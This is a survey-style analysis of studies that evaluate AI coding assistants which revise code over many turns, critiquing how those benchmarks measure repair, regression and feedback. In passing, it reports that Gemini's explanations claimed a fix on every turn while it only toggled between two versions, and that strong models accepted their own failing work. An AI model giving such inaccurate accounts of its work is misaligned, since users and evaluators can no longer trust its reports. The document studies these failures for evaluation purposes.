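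A fairer comparison would give the assistant bugs that developers have already fixed, then run the same tests on the assistant's fixes and the developers'. When a developer's fix later failed, the evaluator could turn the new bug report into one of the tests. In the graphics example, that test would check whether the assistant's fix for the first crash also worked on i830 chips.

Even this comparison could favour the assistant. The model may have seen the later fixes during training, and the tests would cover failures that the developers' fixes caused over years of use. Nobody would have used the assistant's fixes for that long, so the tests could miss unusual failures they cause. To reduce this advantage, the evaluator could use recent bugs and add tests written without looking at either fix.

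## Experiments in which models revise the same code

Experiments with AI models avoid some of the gaps in project records because researchers can save every version of the code, choose what feedback the model gets, and run the same tests after every turn. In the experiments below, the requirement stays the same while the model revises its answer. The feedback ranges from none to a detailed review by another model.

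### Revising without outside evidence

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, gave four models 50 Python problems and asked for 11 revisions of each answer. Some prompts were vague, such as "make it better", while others specified faster or more readable code. From the second turn on, the model received only its latest answer and the new instruction, without the original problem.

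Most of the revisions made the code worse. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-20B passed the most tests on the first turn, but their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Claude's first-turn pass rate was 90% when the prompts asked for speed. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B started lower, also declined early and never recovered. Under the vague prompts, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length.

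When 90% of the programs are already correct, revision can break nine for every one it can fix, and these prompts gave the models no reason to leave a correct program alone. Some of the failures may also be superficial, since a model that is no longer shown the problem might rename a variable that the tests look for. On hard mathematics problems, the same procedure raised Claude's accuracy from 32.4% to 45.2%, so evaluators shouldn't assume that results from mathematics apply to code.

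Wang-Lin and colleagues asked for corrections more directly. They took 20 competitive programming problems and, for each, 40 C++ programs that people had submitted, some correct and some incorrect. On every turn, the model received the current program and a warning that it might or might not contain bugs, but not the program's earlier versions or the problem it was supposed to solve.

The model either rewrote the whole file or fixed only the most important bug it could find. In one set of runs, it always chose its most likely output, and the run ended when an earlier version came back. These runs produced the following rates per turn:

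| Model and type of edit | Repair rate, programs first right | Damage rate, programs first right | Repair rate, programs first wrong | Damage rate, programs first wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one bug | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one bug | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

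The repair rate was higher than the damage rate in only one case, when Gemini rewrote whole files that had started out wrong. In a second set of runs, which allowed some randomness and lasted up to 100 turns, the damage rate was higher than the repair rate in every case, though sometimes only slightly.

The rates also depended on whether the programs were right at first. Under the two-rate formula, Gemini's rates for rewriting whole files imply a limit of about 20% for programs that started right and 58% for those that started wrong. An evaluator who measured only one group would forecast the other poorly.

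Fixing one bug at a time led to more and longer cycles in which the model made and undid the same edits. In one cycle, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a calculation of a domain name's length on one turn and restored it on the next. Both times, its explanation supported the version it was replacing. An evaluator who counted the fixes Gemini reported would have recorded a repair on every turn, although the program only switched between two versions.

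Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside Qwen2.5-7B that affected how readily it edited code. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, which preserved every correct program but repaired none of the wrong ones. A model can therefore have a low damage rate just because it rarely changes anything, so evaluators need to report the damage rate together with the repair rate.

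Both models were small and had to guess what each program was for. An assistant that knows what the user wants should damage the code less.

### Checking its own result

*3DCodeEdit* (2026) tested recent models that did know the request. In each task, a model receives a program that builds a 3D object and a request to change the object, such as turning an armchair into a rocking chair. An edit succeeds if the program runs and passes a checklist of whether each requested change was made and the rest of the object is intact. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged the checklist items from images of the object and agreed with human judgments on 90.4% of a sample.

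The study tested revision on 312 tasks, with up to eight revisions of each edit. In one setting, the model reread its own code and returned it unchanged if it found nothing to revise. This raised GPT-6.1-sol's success rate from 64.7% to 71.5% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 67.6% to 68.3%. When the models could also see images of their results, the rates rose to 76.0% and 74.0%.

Some of these gains may come from error messages rather than self-criticism, because the models received one whenever a program failed to run. On the full benchmark, about 4% of GPT-6.1-sol's first edits failed to run or produced no image. Fixing such failures could account for much of its improvement from rereading the code.

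The strong models accepted their own work too easily. After looking at the images, GPT-6.1-sol revised its work only 0.3 times per task on average, yet 24% of its final edits failed. An evaluator who ends a session when the assistant accepts its own work would miss these failures.

### Revising after failed tests

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval, a widely used benchmark. If a program failed its tests, the model received the problem, its latest program and the error message. It could revise the program up to four times. The table shows how many problems each model first solved at each stage:

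| Model | First attempt | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 110 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 136 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 124 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 143 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3 32B | 144 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 142 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 16 |

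Every model's score improved, but no score could fall because the model stopped revising a program once it passed. The score also counted partial fixes that passed the visible tests, as in the earlier example of such a loop.

Some of the repairs also had little to do with programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes mixed its reasoning with its code, so the software that ran the tests couldn't extract the program. A later answer in a cleaner format would count as a repair.

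The models did better when the error message pointed to the fault. They eventually repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. The error message for an undefined name identifies the missing name, while a wrong answer may give little indication of where the calculation went wrong.

Arimbur also followed individual problems from one attempt to the next. Llama 3.1 8B made a persistent error on one problem, giving wrong answers on all five attempts. On another, Scout's error kept changing, from the wrong type of data to a wrong answer and back, before the program passed. On a third, Maverick's program gave a wrong answer, then used an undefined name, then gave two more wrong answers, and then ran out of time.

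Arimbur calls Maverick's sequence "thrashing" but sees Scout's as a sign that the model was restructuring its approach. Yet the two sequences looked much alike until Scout's program passed. The type of error doesn't show whether the model has fixed a fault, because five wrong answers in a row could come from one untouched fault or from five different ones. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would have to record which inputs failed after every attempt.

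LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, tracked individual error messages. They asked GPT-5.2 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2 and Mistral Large to describe systems such as vehicles and medical devices in SysML v2, a formal language for engineers. A commercial checker listed the errors in each description and highlighted the code responsible. The models passed on the first attempt in 309 of 604 cases and within seven revisions in the rest.

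The researchers compared the messages before and after each revision. Of 1,502 distinct messages, 1,262 disappeared after the next revision and 240 remained. In 155 of these 240 cases, the checker highlighted the same code as before, so the researchers concluded that the model hadn't addressed the error. In the other 85, the checker highlighted different code, which suggested that the model had tried to fix the error and failed.

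This method can misjudge both success and failure. It counted an error as gone if the message changed, even if the model had only replaced it with a related error. The right repair may also lie outside the highlighted code. If a highlighted line refers to something the description never defines, the model may leave that line unchanged and try to add the definition elsewhere, but get it wrong. The checker also accepts any well-formed description, including one of the wrong system.

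Other checks can test requirements that ordinary tests don't cover, such as naming style or the choice of algorithm. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) reports that four turns of feedback about unmet requirements raised the share of requirements that models met from 63.0% to 83.4%. The 63.0% figure matches the paper's initial score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

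### Why later turns repair less

In both the HumanEval and SysML experiments, the first revision produced by far the most repairs. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, treat this kind of decline as a loss of debugging ability. They fit an exponential curve to the effectiveness of successive attempts:

```text
effectiveness at attempt t = E₀ × e^(−λt)
```

Here *E₀* is the initial effectiveness and *λ* is the rate of decay. From *λ*, they calculate when effectiveness will have fallen by a chosen percentage, and suggest stopping or starting again at that point. They tested 18 models, most of them small or now old, on HumanEval. The median *λ* was about 0.76, so effectiveness falls by 78% after two attempts. This is the basis for their claim that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts.

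But the decline has another possible cause. As noted earlier, models tend to repair the easy failures first, which leaves fewer and harder problems for later attempts. The two earlier experiments can help to separate these explanations, because they allow us to compare the number of repairs with the number of cases still failing. The HumanEval figures combine all seven models:

| Revision | SysML cases repaired | SysML repair rate | HumanEval cases repaired | HumanEval repair rate |
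|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 of 295 | 68% | 78 of 229 | 34% |
| 2 | 60 of 94 | 64% | 21 of 151 | 14% |
| 3 | 23 of 34 | 68% | 16 of 130 | 12% |
| 4 | 9 of 11 | 82% | 4 of 114 | 4% |

The models made 70% fewer SysML repairs in the second revision than in the first, and 89% fewer in the third. They made fewer repairs because fewer cases were left, but they kept repairing about two thirds of the remaining cases. A curve fitted to the number of repairs would therefore show rapid decay without any loss of ability.

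Such a curve could make a better model look worse because its repairs decline faster. If a model repairs a constant share *r* of the remaining failures each time, the number of repairs decays at a rate of *λ* = −ln(1 − *r*). This rate is about 1.1 for a model that repairs two thirds of the remaining failures each time and about 0.1 for one that repairs a tenth.

It isn't clear how far this problem affects the index. Adnan and Kuhn say that their measure represents the independent influence of each attempt, but their main text doesn't give the formula. Llama 2 7B had the slowest decay in their results (*λ* = 0.12). It solved 4% of the problems on the first attempt and 11% after six. The curve fitted its results poorly, and Adnan and Kuhn advise relying on the initial score in such cases.

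On HumanEval, the repair rate itself fell from 34% to 4%. Differences in difficulty among the failures can explain this, though their shrinking number can't. If the models had a 65% chance of repairing 119 of the 229 failures at each revision and no chance of repairing the other 110, they would be expected to repair 77, 27, 9 and 3 in successive revisions, close to the actual 78, 21, 16 and 4. These assumptions were made to fit the data, so the match shows that the repair rate could have fallen this far without any loss of ability, but doesn't prove that the models stayed equally capable.

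To test whether earlier failures also hold a model back, researchers can give it the same problem again without them.

### Fresh attempts as a control

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2024) questioned the value of revision. According to Arimbur's summary, GPT-4 gained a lot from repairing its own code, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse.

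Even a clear gain after revision may come only from the extra attempts. As with nominal pairs, researchers can check this by giving the model the same number of fresh attempts and counting the problem as solved if any attempt passes.

Arimbur ran this comparison for four models, allowing five attempts at each HumanEval problem:

| Model | Solved with up to four revisions | Solved with five fresh attempts |
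|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 126 | 131 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 153 | 149 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 147 | 141 |
| Qwen3 32B | 152 | 152 |

The differences are small. Llama 3.3 70B solved 17 problems by revising its code, but fresh attempts would have solved most of that number. The conditions also differed in that only the fresh attempts used randomness to produce different programs.

Arimbur concludes that revision is always more efficient because it used fewer tokens. With Llama 3.3 70B, revision used 112,000 tokens and fresh attempts used 231,000. However, revision stopped when a program passed, while the fresh attempts apparently continued to five on every problem. Revision used about 475 tokens per attempt and fresh attempts about 280, so fresh attempts would probably have used fewer tokens in total if they had also stopped at the first success.

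*Studying and Understanding the Effectiveness and Failures of Conversational LLM-Based Repair* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that independent attempts fixed more bugs than revision did. The researchers rebuilt ChatRepair, a repair tool that revises its patches in a conversation with gpt-3.5-turbo, and tested it on a sample of 53 real Java bugs. With 24 requests per bug, ChatRepair fixed 18 bugs and independent attempts fixed 23. The researchers compared each patch with the developer's own fix, so passing the tests wasn't enough to count as a fix.

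In the stage of ChatRepair meant to produce patches that pass all the tests, 65% of the patches were duplicates. If that share held throughout, 24 requests would yield only about eight different patches. An evaluator who reports the number of turns should therefore also report how many different programs those turns produced.

Adnan and Kuhn combined the two approaches. After some revisions, they cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. They tried this with nine models, restarting each at two points. Restarts improved the final score in 16 of the 18 comparisons and lowered it by one problem in the other two. Llama 3.1 8B solved up to 135 problems with a restart and 119 without.

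So harder problems explain only part of the decline. The failed code or conversation also held the models back, which matches the earlier finding that small models repeat themselves less when researchers remove the history. Many of the models recovered after a restart, so they hadn't lost the ability to solve these problems. Difficulty still matters, because Llama 3.1 8B left 29 problems unsolved even in its better set of restarts.

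These comparisons all use models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether a fresh attempt is still competitive with revision for the strongest assistants of late 2026, which may make better use of error messages.

### Feedback from another reviewer

A reviewer can explain a failure in more detail than a test can, which may help because models often misdiagnose faults. Chen and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo to analyse each bug before fixing it. According to their table, the patch was correct in 35 of the 66 cases where the analysis was fully correct. Where the analysis was wrong, the patch was correct in only one of 130 cases.

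*3DCodeEdit* compared several kinds of review on the same tasks. GPT-6-luna reviewed every model's work except its own, which GPT-6.1-sol reviewed. The reviewer wrote its own checklist from the request and compared images of the object before and after the edit. It had no access to the benchmark's checklist, so that checklist served as a kind of held-out test. In one setting, the model being reviewed received only a list of which items had passed or failed. In another, it also received a description of the errors and advice on fixing them.

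| Model | First edit | Own check of the images | Full description from the same model in a separate conversation | Reviewer's pass/fail list | Reviewer's full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 64.7% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 75.6% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.6% | 74.0% | 83.3% | 81.7% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.6% | 55.4% | 69.9% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 36.9% | 49.7% | 61.5% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
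| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.0% | 33.0% | 37.2% | 43.6% | 50.3% |

The full description worked better than the pass/fail list for all five models. For GPT-6.1-sol, it raised the success rate by ten points while reducing the average number of revisions from 3.4 to 2.8. Extra attempts can't explain that gain, so the added detail probably helped. For Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was only 1.3 points.

The reviewer didn't have to be better at the task than the model it reviewed. GPT-6-luna succeeded on only 36.9% of its own first edits, but its reviews helped the three strongest models about as much as their own reviews did. Qwen3.8-27B benefited much more from GPT-6-luna's reviews than from its own.

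This is mixed evidence that a checker should be independent of the author. The strong models didn't need a different model as their reviewer, but they did better with a review from a separate conversation than when they checked the images themselves. The fresh context may have helped, as Anthropic's advice suggests. But the separate review also followed a stricter procedure, breaking each requirement into parts and checking them one by one. An experiment would have to use the same procedure in both settings to isolate the effect of fresh context.

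The researchers also had five models judge 210 checklist items, first from images of the objects and then from the code alone. Without the images, every model agreed less often with human judgments, by 4.2 to 9.5 points. In one edit, a rail that was supposed to tilt backwards tilted forwards because a later step in the program changed its position. The mistake was hard to spot in the code but obvious in the image. A reviewer who only reads the code for this kind of program, as a traditional inspector does, will miss some faults that a user would notice immediately.

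The comparison between a reviewer and a model's own check doesn't control for the number of attempts. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 2.8 revisions with the full review but only 0.3 when it checked its own images, so the review gave it more chances to succeed. The researchers also gave the model more time to reason before a single edit, which raised its success rate to at most 74.7%. This makes extra computation less likely to explain the whole gain, but it doesn't test the effect of extra attempts. A better control would have GPT-6.1-sol write about four fresh edits for each task and let the same reviewer choose among them.

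## Benchmarks in which requirements change between turns

Few users spend a whole session asking an assistant to fix the same program. In the online shop, a user might ask for the average of a customer's paid orders, then for refunds to be left out, then for the result in the customer's own currency. The assistant has to make each change while keeping the earlier features working. If the requirement stayed fixed, it could protect a correct program by leaving it alone, but here that would mean failing the new request.

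A new request can also make old behaviour wrong. Suppose the shop first asks the program to show zero for customers who have never paid, then asks for a blank instead. A test that checks for zero is now wrong, so an evaluator has to update the old tests as well as write new ones.

Small failure rates compound over a session in which requirements change between turns. Suppose an assistant meets 95% of new requests and, independently, keeps all earlier behaviour intact on 95% of turns. It then does both on about 90% of turns. If it never repaired its mistakes, about 36% of its programs would still be fully correct after ten turns.

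### One program over many turns

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, on 26 tasks. Each task has 5 to 15 turns, which the paper calls rounds, for a total of 227. An agent keeps the same files and conversation throughout a task. The requests describe what the program should do, and the tests run the program without inspecting its code, so agents can pass with quite different code.

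After each turn, the tests check every requirement that still applies. When a request makes a test obsolete, a new test replaces it. Some requests add a feature, some correct an earlier one, and some, which the researchers call conflicts, overturn a basic assumption. Every task includes at least one correction and one conflict.

In one 15-turn task, the agent builds a tool for processing data files. Turn 5 changes the type of checksum (a short code that shows whether a file has changed) and where the tool stores it. Turn 10 renames the field that holds the checksum. Turn 15 changes another code, used for rows of data. An agent that makes the turn 15 change correctly still fails if its edit brings back the old field name.

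Shen and colleagues report two main scores. For the multi-turn score, an agent gets four attempts at each task, and an attempt ends at the first turn in which the agent fails any test. The agent gets credit for the turns it passed in its longest attempt, so passing the first six turns of a ten-turn task earns 60%. The final score is the average over tasks.

For the single-turn score, the agent gets one attempt at each turn separately. Before each turn, the researchers set up the files with a reference solution to all the earlier turns. The score is the share of all 227 turns that the agent passes. These are some of the results:

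| Agent | Multi-turn score | Single-turn score | Tasks completed in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0% | 76.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 74.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 78.9% | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2% | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.3% | 7.9% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.7% | 46.7% | 11.5% |

Twelve of the 13 agents scored 22 to 40 points higher on the single-turn version than on the multi-turn version. The exception, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored lower on the single-turn version. The researchers attribute this to its many first-turn failures, but those would lower its multi-turn score and don't explain why its single-turn score was even lower. The ranking also changed between versions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best single-turn score but only the third-best multi-turn score.

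The newest models tested in this section's studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both are older than GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which *3DCodeEdit* tested, so the best assistants of late 2026 would probably score higher.

### What the gap measures

Shen and colleagues conclude that agents often fail because they have to build on their own earlier code. But some of the gap comes from the scoring rule. If an agent had a 76.7% chance of passing each turn of a nine-turn task, whatever state its code was in, a single attempt would score 33% on average, because it ends at the first failure. The best of four attempts would score about 69% on average if the attempts were independent, and 33% if they always failed at the same turns. Claude Opus 4.7's score of 54.0% lies between the two, so a gap of this size could appear even if the model's own code were as good a starting point as the reference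 solution.

In a turn-by-turn comparison, agents passed 57.0% of the 21,234 turns in the single-turn test that they had failed in the multi-turn test. But each run can include at most one failed turn that the agent attempted, and there were only 3,657 recorded runs, so at least 83% of the "failed" turns must have been ones the agents never reached. Passing those turns from a reference solution is weak evidence of how the agents would have done with their own code.

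The decline over turns has a similar problem. On average, agents passed the first turn of 46.7% of tasks in at least one attempt, but only 21.3% were still passing at turn 5. Single-turn scores stayed between 52% and 57% from turn 3 to turn 8, which the researchers take as evidence that the agents' accumulated code caused the decline. But the score can never recover after a failed turn, so some decline is expected whatever the cause. Of the cases that passed turn 1, 78% also passed turn 2, and the share that continued was 74%, 85% and 93% over the next three turns, so agents that got further didn't fail more often. The remaining cases probably involved stronger agents and easier tasks, so these figures don't show that the accumulated code was harmless.

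A better test would separate the effects of the code and the conversation. The single-turn test gives an agent cleaner files and apparently a new conversation too. Researchers could instead give an agent its own earlier code in a new conversation, or replace that code with the reference solution partway through an existing conversation.

The multi-turn score also overstates what a user would experience in one respect, because a user normally gets only one attempt. By turn 3, at least one of the four attempts was still passing in 26.9% of cases, but all four were still passing in only 7.7%.

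### Failures and recovery

Shen and colleagues used a language model to label each failed turn that an agent had attempted, then personally checked the labels. Missed requirements accounted for 87% to 90% of the failures in weak, middling and strong agents. Regressions made up 2.4% of failures on requests that added a feature and 11.2% on corrections. On conflicts, 14.9% of failures came from obsolete behaviour the agent had left in place.

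More than half of weak agents' failures came in the first fifth of a task, before they had built much that they could break, so their low share of regressions doesn't show that they preserve old behaviour well. Regressions made up 35% of the strongest agents' failures at turn 2, but that is only about six of 17 cases.

The researchers stop at the first failure because later results would mix the difficulty of the new request with the effects of old damage. This shows where a program first went wrong, but not whether the agent could have recovered. Suppose two assistants each break a working program on 20% of turns. The first repairs 60% of its broken programs on the next turn, and the second never repairs any. Both would have the same expected multi-turn score. But by the two-rate formula, the first would have a working program about 75% of the time in a long session, while the second's program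 would eventually break and stay broken. The single-turn score doesn't measure recovery either, because the reference solution removes the damage. Shen and colleagues suggest testing recovery separately.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) lets agents continue after a failure. It tests 15 models on 36 problems with 196 turns in total. An agent keeps its own code but starts each turn without the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests or their results. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, and in later turns it has to add support for other programming languages. An agent that built the first version around Python alone may have to rewrite much of it.

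GPT-5.5 did best, passing every old and new test on 14.8% of turns, but no model passed every turn of any problem. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests on 28.1% of turns, and on nearly half of those it failed at least one older test. Some of these failures were probably regressions, but others may have been faults from earlier turns that it had never fixed.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured whether the code became harder to change. The share of its complexity in already complex functions rose in 77% of runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5%. Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code but didn't slow its decline. Experiments cited by Mäntylä and Lassenius suggest that this decline could make later faults harder to fix.

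By this measure, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects written by humans. The human projects also declined less often and by smaller amounts. However, the researchers based some of their rules for detecting redundant code on the habits of coding agents, so the measure may miss habits that are more common among people.

### Regressions over eight turns

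Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, looked specifically at whether new requests broke old behaviour. They took 542 short Python problems and gave six models the same series of requests for each one. After solving the problem, the model had to:

- check for invalid input (turn 2)
- accept numbers written as text (turn 3)
- store results for reuse (turn 4)
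- add a feature (turn 5)
- turn the function into a class, which groups related code (turn 6)
- add logging or usage statistics (turn 7)
- make the algorithm faster (turn 8)

After every turn, the researchers ran the original problem's tests, adapting only the way they called the code from turn 6 onwards. The table shows the average share of those tests that passed:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 6 | Turn 8 |
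|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.9% | 74.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6% | 80.4% | 78.5% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5% | 63.5% | 61.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7% | 49.5% | 66.5% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 77.5% | 24.7% | 56.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 49.5% | 47.4% | 31.6% |

Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the problems ended with fewer tests passing than at the start. Most models lost the most at turn 2 or 3. Ma and colleagues say that later turns rarely restored lost behaviour, but their own figures include some large recoveries that a benchmark would have missed if it stopped at the first failure. The average for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B more than doubled between turns 3 and 6, and Qwen3-32B's rose by 17 points.

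The researchers then tried two ways of preventing regressions. One was to remind the model of all earlier requests before each new one. The other was a gate that ran the original tests after each turn. If the pass rate had fallen, the model received its last passing version, the number of failed tests and one chance to retry the request.

The gate worked much better. With DeepSeek-V3, it reduced the share of problems that lost behaviour from 43.2% to 12.5%, and the final pass rate was 87.9% instead of 75.8%. About 3.5 points of that difference appeared at turn 1, before the gate could act, because the model's answers varied between runs. With Llama 3.1 8B, the final pass rate rose from 31.6% to 47.3%.

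The reminders barely reduced DeepSeek-V3's decline. Measured from its starting score in each condition, it lost 11.1 points over the conversation with them and 11.8 without, which suggests that forgetting wasn't its main problem. Four annotators reached a similar conclusion from 384 failures across all six models, attributing 56% to conflicts between new and old code and 21% to lost context.

The gate's benefit may be smaller in practice, because the tests that triggered the retries also produced the final score. The researchers also hardly tested the new requests, so a model that ignored turns 2 to 5 would keep its first-turn score. The gate could therefore reward a model for preserving old behaviour by leaving out new features.

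### When old tests may no longer apply

The original tests required the same outputs at every turn, even though some later requests might have changed which outputs were correct. Suppose a function picks the whole numbers out of a mixed list, and an old test passes only if the function leaves out the text "5". At turn 3, the user asks for the function to accept numbers written as text. A model could reasonably convert "5" to a number and include it. The old test would then record a regression, even though the model had done what the user asked.

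Ma and colleagues told the models to preserve earlier requirements, so they could argue that the old tests should still apply when a new request clashes with them. But a user who made these requests might disagree, and the researchers don't report checking for clashes. The largest losses came at the turns that changed which inputs were valid, where clashes are most likely. The figure of 40% to 73% may therefore include some changes that the user wanted.

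Many of the losses still look like real mistakes. In 28.6% of the failures the annotators examined, the model had added a check that rejected valid input. Another 26.6% involved new logic that contradicted old logic, and any failures caused by conflicting requests are more likely to be in this group. The gate's success with DeepSeek-V3 also shows that the model could usually write code that passed the old tests, though it doesn't show that this code met the new requests.

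EvoCode-Bench avoids this problem by rewriting a test when a later request replaces the behaviour it checks. Someone has to decide what each new request changes, which is partly why the benchmark has only 26 tasks.

### A hundred turns, with and without feedback

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates this work by limiting the benchmark to one kind of program. The agent builds a server that stores records, such as a coffee roaster's batches and subscriptions, and answers requests from other programs. Over the next 100 turns, the user asks for several changes at a time, such as renaming a field, adding another and counting all the batches. The benchmark software keeps an exact description of what the server should do and generates new tests from it after each turn.

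The researchers tested seven models with publicly available weights, using several harnesses (the software that lets a model read files and run commands). Without feedback, a session ended at the first failed test. The best combination, GLM-5 with the Mini-SWE harness, passed an average of 6.2 turns. Many failures were small mistakes in checking data, such as accepting an empty value where the instructions prohibited one.

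The agents did much better when they could see which tests had failed and retry each turn up to twice. With another harness, OpenCode, GLM-5's average rose from 4.5 turns to 57.0. If the chance of passing were the same on every turn, it would have risen from about 82% to 99%. A modest improvement in reliability per turn can therefore make a session last many times longer.

The experiment also helps separate the effect of detailed feedback from the effect of extra attempts. When GLM-5 could retry but learned only that something had failed, it averaged 10.7 turns. Retries alone thus roughly doubled its result, and details of the failures raised it another fivefold. For Qwen3.5-122B, details raised the average from 2.8 turns to 39.4. As in earlier experiments, an assistant benefits most from feedback that helps it find the fault.

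As with the gate, the agent retried using feedback from the same tests that determined whether it passed, although new tests on later turns may catch some partial fixes. Sobal and colleagues also note that most users can't provide such detailed feedback.

The harness mattered almost as much as the feedback. With the same retries, GLM-5 averaged 57.0 turns on OpenCode but 15.1 on Mini-SWE, where Qwen3.5-122B had the highest average. Some sessions ended for reasons unrelated to the code, such as an agent accidentally shutting down its own harness. An evaluator who reports only the model's name leaves out much of what explains its score.

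### Reaching the same goal in several turns

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) compares making a request in one turn with reaching the same goal over three, whereas the benchmarks discussed so far add new requirements. Its benchmark, MT-Sec, turns 792 single requests into 2,376 three-turn conversations. Some build up the program gradually, some change an earlier request, and others ask the model to reorganise the code. The same tests check the final program in both settings. They cover security as well as correctness, since code can do everything the user asked and still let an attacker run commands on the server.

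The researchers tested 32 models. GPT-5 wrote code that was both correct and secure for 51.4% of the single requests and 39.7% of the conversations. Claude Opus 4 fell from 51.9% to 40.0%. Both models dropped by about 12 percentage points. The paper reports an overall decline of 20–27%, which seems to be relative to the single-turn score.

To test whether longer conversations caused the decline, Rawal and colleagues replaced the first two requests with requests from unrelated tasks. On part of the benchmark, o4-mini scored 56.8% with a single request, 58% after two unrelated ones and 38.7% when it had to build the program gradually, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. For most of the stronger models, scores fell most when they built the program gradually. But the researchers also scored this condition differently, by joining the code from all three turns before testing it, which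 could account for some of the losses.

Most models ranked about the same in conversations as in single-turn tests, but adding an agent harness could change a model's rank. GPT-5 with a harness called Aider had the highest single-turn score, 53.0%, but ranked twelfth in conversations, with 35.8%. The researchers tested only the final code, so they can't show on which turn a security fault appeared or whether the model had briefly fixed it.

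In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) kept the requirement fixed but hid most of it at first. The model received a one-sentence summary of a programming problem and had up to five attempts to solve it. After each attempt, another model playing the user commented on the code. This simulated user had access to the full problem and a correct solution, so it had far more information about the code than most real users would.

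The comments often made up for the missing details. On one set of problems, models passed an average of 33.5% of the tests when they got the full problem and one attempt. When they got only the summary, they passed 3.4% using their own criticism and 42.8% using the user's suggested changes to the code. The results also depended on the form of the comments. On LiveCodeBench, another set of problems, models passed 65.5% after receiving a paragraph of criticism but only 18.3% when the user rewrote the question.

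Some of the ten models moved four places in the ranking between the single-attempt test and the test with a user. The largest changes were on LiveCodeBench, where Pan and colleagues used only 70 problems, so chance may explain some of those changes. The weaker models moved more than the strongest. All ten date from 2024 or earlier, but the results show why an evaluator shouldn't assume that the model that is best at answering a complete request is also the best at using feedback.

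### Comparing the designs

In all six studies, the model works from its own code in at least one test, but the studies differ in what they check and who responds:

| Study | Does the agent's code persist? | What do the tests cover? | Does anyone react to the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Yes, in the multi-turn test | All requirements still in force, after every turn | No, and a failure ends the attempt |
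| Orlanski and colleagues | Yes | New and earlier requirements, after every turn | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes | The original problem only, after every turn | Only the gate, when the researchers use it |
| Sobal and colleagues | Yes | The whole current specification, after every turn | Test reports, when the researchers allow retries |
| Rawal and colleagues | Yes | The final goal, after the last turn | No |
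| Pan and colleagues | Yes, the latest version | The full original problem, after every attempt | Yes, a simulated user |

None of these studies combines changing requirements and cumulative tests with a user who reacts to the assistant's work. StaminaBench comes closest, but its feedback is a test report rather than a user's complaint. UserSWE partly fills this gap with a simulated user.

Assistants are harder to compare when the user reacts to their work, because their sessions soon diverge. If one assistant breaks the checkout page, its user will ask for a repair, while the other assistant's user moves on to the next feature. An evaluator could keep the order of new features fixed and let the user report failures in between. The results should include the share of features that worked on the first try, the share that worked after feedback, and the amount of feedback each assistant needed.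 Otherwise, an assistant that made more mistakes could score the same as one that made fewer, because its user gave it more help.

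## Pull-request records of AI-written code under review

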